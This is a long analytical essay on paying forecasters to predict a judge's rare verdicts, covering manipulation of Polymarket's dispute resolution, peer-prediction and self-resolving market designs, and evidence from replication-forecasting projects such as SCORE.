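After the draw, the organiser can keep the selected papers secret from the public but not from the reviewers, and a reviewer can offer to sell a verdict. The lottery therefore protects the panel for only part of the process. The organiser should keep the time between the draw and the verdict short, but this is awkward when the purpose of the scheme is a long and careful deliberation.

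Abramowicz's immigration scheme removes one motive for bribery. The verdict can't affect the applicant, so only people who have bet on the case gain by changing it.

When bettors know who will settle a question, they can put pressure on that person, as happened to the journalist Emanuel Fabian. In March 2026 he wrote for the Times of Israel that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. Fabian's *86 minutes left. You are the only one responsible for your life* describes how Polymarket bettors threatened to kill him unless he changed the report. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he hadn't known the report mattered to a bet. Fox News quotes his account of a bettor who offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change it.

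### How token holders settle Polymarket's disputes

Buterin proposed guarding against a corrupt Doug by replacing him with a DAO, an organisation whose members vote through software on a blockchain. He thought the public could trust a large group not to coordinate against them, and that its votes would be more transparent and predictable than one man's decisions. Polymarket has since tried something similar with large sums at stake.

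*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the procedure. Someone proposes an outcome and deposits a bond. If nobody disputes the outcome within a set period of between two hours and two days, it becomes final. If someone disputes it, holders of a digital token called UMA vote in secret and reveal their votes afterwards, and those who voted for the losing side forfeit some of their tokens. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counted 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those settled this way.

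Most of these disputes aren't attacks. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half arose because someone had proposed an outcome before the specified time. Others come from loose wording, as when traders bet heavily on whether President Zelensky of Ukraine would wear a suit and then argued over whether his jacket was one. *Mantic Monday* reviewed several notorious disputes and concluded that all but one were honest disagreements about ambiguous rules.

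The exception is a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025. The vote went to yes even though no qualifying agreement existed. According to *Mantic Monday*, holders of yes contracts campaigned while Polymarket's staff were away, and a last-minute correction from the company came too late. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that one large token holder cast many of the yes votes. Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its own clarification but let it stand.

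A large electorate is also a weaker safeguard if a few members hold most of the votes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, found that five accounts controlled 45.6% of UMA votes and 13 controlled over 65%, enough to pass any decision. It also notes that the rules reward agreement with the majority, so a voter who knows the right answer may still vote for the wrong one if large holders appear to favour it.

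Many voters also bet. Barron's (2026) randomly sampled 50 votes and found that in 36 of them, some voters had live bets on the market they were deciding. All of those voters voted in line with their bets. This doesn't show how many votes the bets changed, because someone who has studied the evidence may bet on the right answer and then honestly vote for it. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by The Defiant, found voters with a stake in only about one in five disputes, which would still be too many for a jury.

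In one respect, Samantha's papers are more exposed to manipulation than Polymarket's questions, because no public fact can prove that a paper deserved a 5 instead of a 7. Outsiders could see that the vote on whether Ukraine had signed a deal was wrong, since the answer was on the public record.

### Pushing the thing that settles the bet

Traders can also tamper with the evidence that judges use. *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Polymarket settled it using a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group. A few hours before the deadline, the map showed a Russian advance that hadn't happened. The false advance disappeared from the map after the market had paid out, and the institute said the change was unapproved and dismissed a staff member.

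Dai and colleagues measured a more systematic version of this. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of bitcoin rises over a five-minute window. Someone who holds the contract can buy or sell bitcoin in the last few seconds to tip the result. After the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each window. Part of the resulting price change disappeared within another ten seconds, as one would expect if the trades weren't based on real news.

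They classified about 1,600 windows as manipulated, the 10% with the most unusual late trading. A side that the market gave at least a 90% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time in ordinary windows, but 34% of the time when a late push ran against it. Of roughly 243,000 accounts, they identified 821 that profited from the manipulated windows and otherwise broke even. Those accounts made $8.2 million, mostly at the expense of small traders.

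This method identifies manipulators by their profits, so it may include some who were only lucky. Stronger evidence comes from August, when Polymarket stopped settling the contract on the bitcoin price at a single instant. It soon began to use the average over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. The unusual trading largely disappeared. The 921 accounts identified by the same method had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change, and they made $8,000 over an equally long period afterwards. Some of that drop would have happened anyway because some accounts had been lucky, but luck can't account for a fall of 99.9%.

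Samantha's organiser could apply the same principle by using several reviewers. If one of five reviewers raises her score by 5 points for a bribe, the average rises by 1 point. The median may not move, and a briber must control three of the five reviewers to set it wherever she likes.

### Arguments written for the judge

Forecasters can openly influence a verdict by arguing for it. Gooen suggested that some would learn which arguments and data Samantha values and write summaries for her. The summaries could save her time and improve her reviews, because a forecaster may have found an error she would miss. He also saw that they could bias her, since the forecasters choose what to include.

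A forecaster who has bet on a low score has a reason to list every flaw in a paper and leave out its strengths, though everything she writes may be true. If everyone who writes to Samantha has bet the same way, Samantha hears only one side, and the forecasters will appear to have predicted her verdict when they partly caused it. The more persuasive the forecasters are, the greater the danger, which matters especially if they are AIs.

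Christiano's scheme deals with this by giving Judy a bettor on each side. In Samantha's case, the organiser could ask for one summary from someone who has bet on a high score and one from someone who has bet on a low score. The organiser could also withhold the summaries from a random half of her reviews. If the forecasts match her scores much better when she has read the summaries, either the summaries are helping her find what the forecasters found or they are leading her to agree without good reason. A second reviewer with plenty of time could check a few of those papers to see which.

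### A judge who reads the price

A judge with no stake and no contact with forecasters can still spoil the market by letting its prices influence the verdict. If Samantha is judging a paper and sees it trading at 70%, she might assume that the forecasters know something and mark it more generously. This is partly sensible, because a price contains information, but it makes pushing the price much cheaper.

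Suppose Samantha's own reading would give the paper a 40% chance of a 7 or more, and she gives that reading and the price equal weight. When the author pushes the price to 70%, the chance of a 7 or more rises to 55%, which is almost exactly what the author paid per contract on average. If nobody corrects the price, the author's expected loss when the lottery draws the paper falls from $19.20 to 41 cents. If Samantha instead gives the price 60% of the weight, the chance rises to 58% and the author expects to make $3.35.

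Deference also hides errors. If prices are 30 points too high and Samantha moves halfway towards them, they will look only 15 points too high when compared with her verdicts. The organiser will believe that the forecasters are twice as accurate as they are, and will trust their prices on the papers she hasn't reviewed. If she always follows the price, her verdicts will reveal no error, however wrong the price is.

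The remedy is to have her record a score before she sees the price, and to settle the bets on that score. She can then look at the price and publish a revised score if she learns something from it. The organiser should also close trading before the draw. On Polymarket, trading usually continues during a dispute, and *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* found that half of the disputed markets had their first new trade within about an hour. Voters can therefore watch the price, or trade, while they decide the outcome.

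### Secret juries, bonds, challenges and audits

Secrecy protects reviewers from threats and bribes, but it can also hide their bets. UMA's voters are mostly anonymous, so journalists had to trace their accounts to discover conflicts of interest. It would be better for the organiser to know who the reviewers are, forbid them to trade, and hide their names from everyone else until the verdict is final. Traders then have to trust the organiser, so this suits a foundation or a university better than an exchange meant to run without a central authority.

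Liu and colleagues' protocol makes dishonest judging expensive by requiring voters to deposit enough money that controlling a vote would put more at risk than anyone could gain from a false result. Anyone who thinks the vote was wrong can pay a bond to send it to a trusted second panel, which can confiscate the deposits of voters who supported a false outcome. Using past Polymarket data, Liu and colleagues estimated that, under ordinary assumptions about the cost of checking, 99% of the markets their protocol accepts would need no more than about $120 in rewards to attract enough voters.

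This would be harder to apply to Samantha's papers. If a bought verdict is worth $5,600 and requires bribing two of the three reviewers, each reviewer would have to deposit at least $2,800. Confiscation also requires an answer that is plainly wrong. If the second panel gives a paper a 6 where the first gave it a 7, the first panel may still have been honest, and few good reviewers would risk $2,800 on whether a colleague shares their taste.

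Paid challenges have a similar limit. They work well against careless errors, which someone can correct for a modest deposit, but their success depends on the body that hears them. Someone challenged the false outcome in the mineral-deal market, but the resulting vote confirmed it.

Another proposal is to let a program judge. In *When prediction markets fail*, published in the newsletter of the venture investor a16z crypto, the political economist Andrew Hall argues that exchanges should fix a particular language model and its instructions before trading begins. Nobody can bribe the model afterwards, although people could still plant false reports in the sources it reads. This is attractive for simple factual questions, but it fits the present scheme less well, because anyone could get the verdict at little cost by running the program, and the organiser could run it on every paper.

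Targeted audits are probably the most useful addition. The organiser can look for prices that one account moved just before trading closed and ask Samantha to check those papers, but it should still pay forecasters only on papers drawn by lottery. It can also send some verdicts to a second panel that doesn't know the first result. Honest reviewers often disagree, so one disagreement proves little. Over dozens of verdicts, though, the organiser can see whether a reviewer's disagreements with the second panel tend to favour whoever had bet the most.

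## Could forecasters be paid without any deliberation at all?

If forecasters will work when each forecast has only a one-in-ten chance of being checked against a verdict, an organiser might hope to drop the checks altogether and pay forecasters for agreeing with one another. This would save judges' time and give people no reason to bribe or threaten judges or argue over verdicts. However, Lehmann (2025) reviewed more than 25 schemes of this kind in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and concluded that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend using them.

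### Scoring forecasters against one another

The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match. One computer game used it to label pictures by showing two players the same image and giving them points if they typed the same word. Lehmann points out that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should just type "lynx" because her partner probably doesn't know the species, so she has no reason to reveal what only she knows.

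Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, tries to fix this. The organiser uses each forecaster's opinion to predict what another forecaster will say, and scores her on how accurate that prediction is. Suppose half of Samantha's papers are good, and a careful reader likes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A careful reader who liked a paper should then think there is a 68% chance that another careful reader liked it too. If she disliked it, the chance is 32%. She only reports "liked" or "disliked", and the organiser enters 68% or 32% for her and applies the quadratic score. If the other reader is honest, she averages 0.78 by telling the truth and 0.65 by saying the opposite.

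But if everyone says "liked" without reading the paper, they all score 0.90 and earn more than honest readers do. The organiser learns nothing about the paper from these answers, yet no forecaster can gain by switching, since a lone "disliked" scores 0.54.

Alice Gao and three colleagues tested peer prediction in 2014 with online workers who played a simple version many times. According to Lehmann, the players soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while a control group on fixed pay was more honest. The test favoured fixed pay because the game made collusion unusually easy and honesty took no effort.

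Later designs look at each person's answers on many papers and pay only for agreement beyond what chance would produce, so saying "liked" every time earns nothing. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this isn't enough. In their example, students mark one another's essays. They can see length, formatting and grammar at a glance, and these vary from essay to essay just as quality does. If one of these features follows the same statistical pattern as careful opinions, students who report it earn the same payments without reading the essays. No scheme that relies on reports alone, without advance knowledge of how opinions are distributed, can rule this out. Samantha's forecasters could likewise all go by how famous a paper's authors are.

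### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that pays forecasters according to a later, better-informed forecast. It works like this:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and states her own probability once.
2. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability, α.
3. The last k forecasters before the close receive a flat fee.
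4. The organiser scores everyone else on how much she improved on the report before hers, using the final report in place of a verdict.

If the organiser wants to score 20 forecasters on average and pay five a flat fee, it sets α at 1/25, or 4%. Write q₀ for the previous report, q for the forecaster's own and r for the final one. She receives

b × [r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))]

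This is called a cross-entropy rule. It pays what the logarithmic market maker would pay on average if a yes verdict had probability r. With b at $100, someone who moves the price from 50% to 70% gains $16.70 if the final report is 80% and loses $17.19 if it is 40%.

A forecaster might lie because she can influence the report that determines her pay. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who believes the probability is 49% but reports 99%. The only forecaster after her knows almost nothing and copies her report, so lying earns her far more than honesty would.

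Having more forecasters after her would remove the temptation to lie. Suppose the price starts at 50%, and everyone knows that a forecaster's research will lead her to believe either 40% or 90%. If she believes 40% and reports it honestly, she earns $2 on average, however many forecasters follow. If she claims 90% instead, later forecasters believe her, but each also has an independent clue that is right 70% of the time.

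| Forecasters after her | Average final report if she claims 90% | Her average payment |
|---|---|---|
| None with any information | 90% | $37 |
| 1 | 87% | $30 |
| 4 | 75% | $4 |
| 5 | 72% | loses $3 |
| 10 | 59% | loses $32 |

With five or more people after her, she does better by telling the truth.

The main theorem generalises this. If k is large enough, honest reporting is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who misreports while the others are honest expects to lose by it. The proof limits the gap between a forecaster's own belief and the final report she expects:

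gap ≤ ¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)ᵏ

Here η is the probability of the least likely clue a forecaster might receive, and 1 − δ measures how similar the least informative forecaster's clues would look if the answer were yes and if it were no. If that forecaster's clue is right 70% of the time, 1 − δ is about 0.92, so each extra forecaster lowers the limit by about 8%.

The theorem assumes that:

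- Forecasters are rational, don't mind risk and share the same beliefs before they receive any private information, and they all know this.
- Different private information always leads to different beliefs, so later forecasters can work out what an earlier one knew.
- Each person's private information is independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed.
- Everyone knows something useful, and nobody's information is conclusive.

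Only the last of these goes beyond the usual assumptions for prediction markets. But the independence assumption is doubtful if most forecasters run similar programs and so make the same mistakes.

The design also needs many forecasters. The theorem's general formula for k has to cover the worst case, so it gives 79 in the example above, where five is enough. If only five people forecast each of Samantha's papers, they would all get the flat fee even with a k of five.

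### What holds the price in place?

The obvious objection is that nothing outside the market ties its price to the truth. Lehmann makes this objection to a similar design, which he calls a bubble without a fundamental value. In that design, people trade until a random moment and contracts pay the closing price.

Srinivasan and colleagues accept that forecasters could all repeat the same meaningless number, but argue that it wouldn't pay. A forecaster who repeats the previous report earns nothing because she hasn't improved on it, whereas honest forecasters expect to earn something. Forecasters could also all swap yes and no, but that would take an implausible amount of coordination.

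This is a good answer when information is free. But with b at $100, an hour's reading earns a forecaster less than the $20 it costs, so they would rather do no work and earn nothing. The scheme saves the judge's time but doesn't reduce what forecasters are paid, because the organiser still has to set b as high on every paper as it would if Samantha reviewed them all, and pay the flat fees as well.

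A harder problem is that the payments don't depend on Samantha at all. The organiser may ask what she would conclude after 40 hours, but if forecasters expect one another to predict a quick reader's reaction, they earn the most by predicting that too. The organiser could then get a forecast of people's first impressions instead of what they would approve of after reflection, and couldn't detect the mistake from the payments.

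Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, considered using such a market to settle disputes about whether one claim is relevant to another. They worried about traders who disagree on fundamentals. If the final trader comes from one camp, the organiser pays traders in the other camp according to a view they reject, and honesty may no longer be their best strategy. They also noted that the theorem requires traders who don't care about the outcome, unlike an author who wants her paper to score well. The random close prevents her from knowing whether her report will be the last. But if the organiser can't verify identities, she can make several of the last k trades herself, and those trades add no independent information.

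Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an organiser with k trusted people could put them at the end of the market. That would restore an anchor, but the organiser would need k trusted people for every question.

They call for experiments on their design, but so far the evidence comes from simpler self-resolving markets, which pay the closing price. Lehmann describes an experiment by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij in which people predicted the share of black balls in an urn. The self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one, but so many participants failed the comprehension check that they may not have known which type of market they were in. In a smaller experiment by Christian Slamka and colleagues, with 78 participants, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance.

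### Predicting a better-informed group

The most encouraging experiment is in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). The organiser divides forecasters into groups and pays each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each group expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

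The experiment randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to one of three conditions and gave each person ten forecasting tasks. One group earned money under a proper scoring rule for predicting real outcomes. Another earned money for predicting what a team of superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The control group had neither incentive. Both paid groups were more accurate than the control group. Lehmann reports that reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than proper scoring, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The two paid groups also spent similar amounts of time on the questions and consulted similar numbers of sources.

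However, only the participants were predicting the other group. As Lehmann points out, the organisers scored the superforecasters against what actually happened. The participants weren't told this, but they had good reason to expect such a team to be close to the truth. So the experiment shows that people work well when predicting a skilled group that has its own reason to be accurate, but not that two ordinary groups would keep each other honest. Karger and colleagues did have two expert teams predict each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams gave fairly similar answers, but nobody can check whether they were right.

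Another experiment found that pay based on peers' answers motivates people less than pay based on real outcomes. Aurélien Baillon and colleagues asked people to guess which of two boxes an experimenter had chosen. Participants could draw a marble from the chosen box as a clue, but only by doing an extra, unpaid task. Lehmann reports that people did the most extra tasks when they were betting on the right answer, fewer when their pay depended on other participants' guesses, and fewest when accuracy earned them nothing.

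### A replication market settled at its own prices

One real market paid its traders without waiting for the results. In *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study*, Forsell and colleagues (2019) invited psychologists to bet on whether 24 published findings would hold up when other laboratories repeated the studies. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly. Lehmann recounts that the replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers settled the bets at the final prices, and none of the psychologists objected.

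This apparent success doesn't test self-resolution, because the psychologists thought they were betting on replication results and so had the ordinary reasons to be accurate. They learned that final prices would determine their pay only after they had finished trading. If the organisers ran a second market, traders might expect to be paid this way again and start to predict the closing price instead of the replication results. An organiser whose judge is running late should therefore refund the bets or wait.

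### Do peer scores reduce the number of verdicts needed?

An organiser could combine the two approaches by using Samantha's verdict on the papers she reviews and peer prediction on the others. This seems better than leaving the other papers unscored, but Gao and colleagues proved that the combination can require more reviews.

They compare it with plain spot checks, in which the organiser pays forecasters according to the verdict when there is one and a fixed amount when there isn't. This is equivalent to random resolution, so honest work again pays only if the resolution rate exceeds the cost of the work divided by the extra reward it earns on a reviewed paper.

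In the example of readers who report "liked" or "disliked", suppose Samantha's verdict matches a careful reader's opinion as often as another careful reader's would. On papers she reviews, someone who reads the paper scores 0.78 on average, and someone who always says "liked" scores 0.72. At $5,000 a point, reading a paper earns an extra $324 on average if Samantha reviews it. If reading takes an hour and the reader values that hour at $20, it is worth doing once she reviews more than 6% of papers.

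Suppose the organiser uses peer prediction on the papers Samantha doesn't review. Forecasters who all say "liked" without reading score 0.90 on each of those papers. As a group, they do better by all reading honestly only if she reviews at least 66% of papers. With plain spot checks, each forecaster decides independently whether reading is worth the effort, but peer prediction adds a reward for going along with everyone else, which the organiser has to exceed.

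More sophisticated peer scores would narrow the gap between 6% and 66%. But Gao and colleagues proved that plain spot checks never need more reviews than the combination if a shared shortcut would pay forecasters at least as well as honesty when there were no reviews and honest work took no effort. Under assumptions they consider natural, this condition held for every scheme they knew of that doesn't require knowing in advance how opinions are distributed. Plain spot checks also give a stronger guarantee, because they make honest work each forecaster's best choice whatever the others do.

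*Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020), a later summary, notes that the proof ignores the cost of the rewards, which is reasonable for marks in a class but not for money. The proof also doesn't cover the self-resolving market, where forecasters who share a shortcut earn almost nothing from it.

Peer scores may be more useful for choosing forecasters than for paying them. Lehmann describes work by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, who scored forecasters in past tournaments by their accuracy on resolved questions and by comparison with their peers on open ones. The combined score was better than past accuracy alone at predicting who would turn out to be accurate, although the advantage shrank as more questions resolved. Samantha's organiser could use such a score to decide whose forecasts to trust while waiting for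 her first verdicts.

### What a small chance of a verdict buys

The organiser can still make research worthwhile when only 1% of questions are resolved, by paying 100 times as much per point, although large payouts carry risks. No payment per point is large enough to do this if no questions are resolved.

Even rare verdicts reward a forecaster for disagreeing with a crowd that is wrong. Suppose 99 forecasters judge papers by their authors' fame and one actually reads the papers. If the organiser pays only on verdicts, she earns more than the others whenever Samantha reviews a paper on which fame is misleading. Under peer prediction, she loses money every time she disagrees with them.

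Finally, verdicts show the organiser how wrong the forecasts are. Forecasters who agree may all be right or may all have made the same mistake, and the organiser can't tell which by comparing their forecasts.

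## How accurate were forecasts when only a few items were later checked?

Two projects have tested parts of Samantha's scheme with real forecasters. In a small 2019 experiment, people predicted a researcher's considered judgements, but she later judged eight of the ten questions. A much larger programme, funded by the US Department of Defense, collected forecasts on 3,000 questions and checked very few of them, but it checked them by experiment rather than deliberation.

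### Predicting one researcher's conclusions

Gooen, Lagerros and Goldhaber (2019), in *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, asked forecasters to predict the conclusions of Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking claims in books. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industry than the rest of Europe had. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first guess. The experiment then had four steps:

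1. Nineteen forecasters, recruited through a mailing list for people interested in forecasting, predicted what she would conclude about each claim after roughly 45 minutes of research. They could see the average forecast and post comments with their sources.
2. A random number generator picked eight of the ten claims.
3. The organisers removed all opinions and probabilities from the comments and gave Van Nostrand what was left. She spent six hours researching the eight claims.
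4. Once she had settled on her answers, she saw the full comments and forecasts and could change her mind. She never did.

Everyone gave a probability distribution instead of a single number, because Van Nostrand's answer was uncertain. She was estimating how confident in the claim she would be after ten more hours of work. Forecasters received a base fee plus an amount that depended on how far they beat the average forecast.

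The average of the 19 forecasts did well. It scored −0.5 on a logarithmic scale where zero is perfect, roughly the score for giving 70% to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's three-minute guesses scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event 5%.

That gap probably overstates what the forecasters knew. A logarithmic score heavily penalizes a distribution that is too narrow, and Gooen and colleagues suspected that much of the improvement came from spreading probability more widely. Part 1 of their report notes that even the forecasters would have scored better if they had mixed their answers with a flat distribution. A harder test would compare the forecasters with Van Nostrand's first guesses after widening those too.

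Other groups did badly. The organisers reran the experiment with online workers, who earned about $15 an hour, with a $35 bonus for the best three. These workers also scored about −4, and their forecasts predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions less accurately than her own first guesses did. Nobody had told them whose judgement they were predicting, which put them at a disadvantage. Two earlier trials, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, had also predicted her judgements poorly. Of the four attempts, only the one with the most motivated forecasters succeeded.

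### What the 2019 experiment cost, and what went wrong

The organisers estimated that getting all 19 people to forecast a claim cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand to study it, even without counting the organisers' own time. They also estimated that a dollar spent on forecasters bought about 72% as much information as a dollar spent on her. These figures imply that the forecasters supplied about 86% as much information as she did.

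At that price, an organiser with ten claims would do better to have her judge them all. A smaller group of forecasters might have been better value, because most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim. But two people chosen at random might not do as well, because the first person to predict was usually one of the best forecasters, and later ones may have stayed close to the average they could see.

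Gooen and colleagues reported several problems. Forecasters had trouble expressing their beliefs as probability distributions. The scoring was so harsh that the organisers doubled the payments after seeing the results. Because forecasters earned money by beating the average, sharing a useful finding reduced a forecaster's own pay, although several wrote detailed comments anyway. Writing questions that outsiders could understand also took a lot of work.

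They also worried that the easiest questions to hand to forecasters may be the least important. Their example is an investor who asks a crowd which start-ups she would fund after studying them. The crowd always answers "none" and is right 99 times out of 100, so its average accuracy is high even though the one company it misses is worth more than all her other decisions combined.

Another weakness is that the forecasters may have partly influenced the verdicts they predicted, because Van Nostrand read evidence they had collected. The organisers checked her consistency by having her research two claims for three more hours each and reread her notes on the others a week later. Her answers hardly changed. This shows that her judgments were consistent, but a second researcher might have reached different conclusions.

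One commenter asked why the organisers needed forecasts. A researcher with 100 questions could hire ten people to investigate ten each, and pay them according to how useful she found their work. She could reward an assistant who convinced her that she was biased, whereas a forecaster who spots her bias earns money only by predicting it. This is a good objection when the researcher has time to read her assistants' reports. When there are too many to read, forecasts have the advantage because software can average and score thousands of forecasts.

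The experiment showed that a motivated group can predict a careful person's conclusions on questions of history. It hardly tested how well this works when few claims are checked, since each claim had an 80% chance of a verdict. Eight verdicts from one judge are also too few to establish how accurate such forecasts usually are.

### Three thousand claims and a few replications

SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested whether forecasts could show which published findings in the social sciences are reliable. The usual check, repeating a study with new data (replication), is slow and expensive. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020) explain in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* that the programme planned to collect forecasts for about 3,000 claims and replicate about 5% of them. A replication would count as a success if it found a statistically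 significant effect in the same direction as the original.

Two teams collected human forecasts. Replication Markets ran surveys and markets on about 300 claims a month between 2019 and 2020. Forecasters answered surveys for a week, then traded for two weeks. The other team, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim. *repliCATS-SCORE*, the paper describing its data, reports that participants gave their judgements in two rounds and that the team combined them with 38 different formulas.

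In the market described in *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon 2021), each trader received 300 free points a round to spend on "yes" and "no" shares. If another team tried to replicate the claim, shares on the correct side paid one point each. If nobody tried, neither kind of share paid anything, and traders didn't get their points back. Points left unspent at the end of the round were also lost.

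This differs from the refund in Samantha's market, but it can still produce honest prices. Suppose "yes" costs r points and "no" costs 1 − r, and a trader thinks the claim would replicate with probability q. At a resolution rate of p, each point she spends returns on average

p × q / r if she buys "yes"

p × (1 − q) / (1 − r) if she buys "no"

Buying "Yes" is the better choice whenever q is greater than r, whatever p is. A trader therefore pushes the price towards her own belief, provided that every claim is equally likely to be selected.

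If claims have different chances of selection, the lack of refunds for unselected claims can discourage traders from correcting prices. Suppose claim A has a 6% chance of selection and its price of 50% is correct. Claim B has a 3% chance, and its price is 50% when it should be 80%. A point spent on A returns 0.06 on average, while a point spent on B returns only 0.048. A trader who knows this will put her points on A and leave B's price uncorrected. With refunds, she would expect no profit on A and would correct B.

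The organisers took precautions against this. According to the invitation to forecasters, *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), an independent team would choose about 200 claims at random, and neither the traders nor the people running the market would know which. But some studies are far easier to repeat than others, so a trader might guess that an online experiment was more likely to be chosen than a ten-year survey. Gordon planned to test for this by asking forecasters which claims they expected the independent team to choose, and by checking whether they had bought more shares in the claims it did choose.

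The prize money was about $9,000 a month, or $900 for each claim the team expected to resolve. Spread over 300 claims, that is $30 a claim for all the traders together, enough to pay one person $20 an hour for only an hour and a half of reading. Traders also had to wait for the market prizes, which depended on replications. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed these, and the programme published its main results only in 2026. The team paid survey prizes monthly, by comparing participants' answers with one another's.

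### How well did the two methods do?

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared the forecasts with 37 replications, or 1.2% of the 3,000 papers. Each replication was large enough to be very likely to detect the original effect if it was real.

| Measure | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
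| Median AUC (range) | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |
| Median share classified correctly (range) | 73% (68–76%) | 68% (59–78%) |

AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well forecasts rank claims. It is the probability that, in a random pair of one claim that replicated and one that didn't, the forecasters gave the first a higher chance of replicating. Random guesses score 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If 18 of the 37 claims replicated and 19 didn't, there are 342 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.76 means the forecasters ranked about 260 of them correctly.

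An organiser who wants to use prices as provisional answers needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. If the forecasters halved every probability, the AUC would stay the same, but a claim with a 70% chance of replicating would appear to have a 35% chance.

The ranges in the table don't show how much luck could have affected the results. They presumably show how the score varied with the formula each team used to combine its forecasts. A standard approximation for the statistical error, with A for the AUC, m for the number of claims that replicated and n for the number that didn't, is

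SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (m × n)

With 18 successes and 19 failures, the standard error is 0.08, so the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.92. Both methods almost certainly beat guessing, but 37 cases are too few to distinguish a mediocre forecaster from an excellent one.

The results also don't show which method is better, because the difference between 73% and 68% is 27 correct answers against 25. If the two teams' errors were moderately correlated, one method could have a true AUC 0.15 higher than the other and the two might still tie in a sample this small. The programme would have needed close to 400 replications to detect a gap of 0.05 at two standard errors.

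How much the traders improved on a simple formula is also unclear. The market's organisers set each starting price from the original study's p-value, a measure of how easily chance alone could have produced the result. Claims with the strongest statistical evidence started at 80%, and the others at 40% or 30%. Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, wrote on his blog that this rule had been 60–70% accurate by itself. At that rate, it would get 22 to 26 of the 37 claims right, compared with 27 for the median forecast. The comparison is rough because the rule's accuracy was measured on other studies, but it is consistent with the traders having contributed very little.

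Forecasters did better on the overall replication rate. In August 2019, before the monthly rounds began, Gordon and colleagues asked 226 people what share of SCORE's replications would succeed, and the average answer was 49%. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 49% of 164 papers replicated by the usual test. The match is less impressive because earlier replication projects had found a similar rate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) also gives a rate of 55% when it counts the 274 claims in those papers separately.

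### A tie between a market and a deliberation

The groups that deliberated in repliCATS were forecasters, not judges like Samantha, and they ranked claims about as well as Replication Markets did. Replication Markets based many of its scores on surveys, so this wasn't purely a comparison of discussion with prices. Still, the result doesn't suggest that group discussion produces better forecasts than collecting separate opinions.

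The traders may still have been unable to predict what the groups would say, because two equally accurate forecasters can be right about different claims. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) describes a related study in which beginners and more experienced participants both judged 100 claims through structured discussion. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly, but the correlation between their judgements was only 0.48, so either group's answers would have been a mediocre forecast of the other's.

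SCORE tentatively suggests that people forecast usefully when they know that hardly any questions will be resolved. Its forecasts were about replications, though, and a replication's result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper, so forecasters couldn't profit by learning a judge's habits. SCORE therefore didn't test whether people can forecast a considered judgement under those conditions. The 2019 experiment tested forecasts of judgement, but with nearly every question resolved.

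Center for Open Science's *Decision markets predict replicability of online experiments* describes a smaller project in which 162 social scientists traded on findings from online experiments. The organisers replicated the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Of the top 12, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom 12. High-priced studies clearly replicated more often than low-priced ones, but the organisers mostly checked the forecasts about which traders were most confident, and two random draws are too few to show how reliable the prices in the middle were.

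### Could software make the forecasts?

If programs could forecast replications as well as people do, an organiser could get a forecast for every paper. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempts funded by SCORE, called Synthetic Markets, MACROSCORE and A+. In Synthetic Markets, software agents traded with one another. The other two drew on measurable features of papers, networks of linked facts, and programs that break a text down into its arguments.

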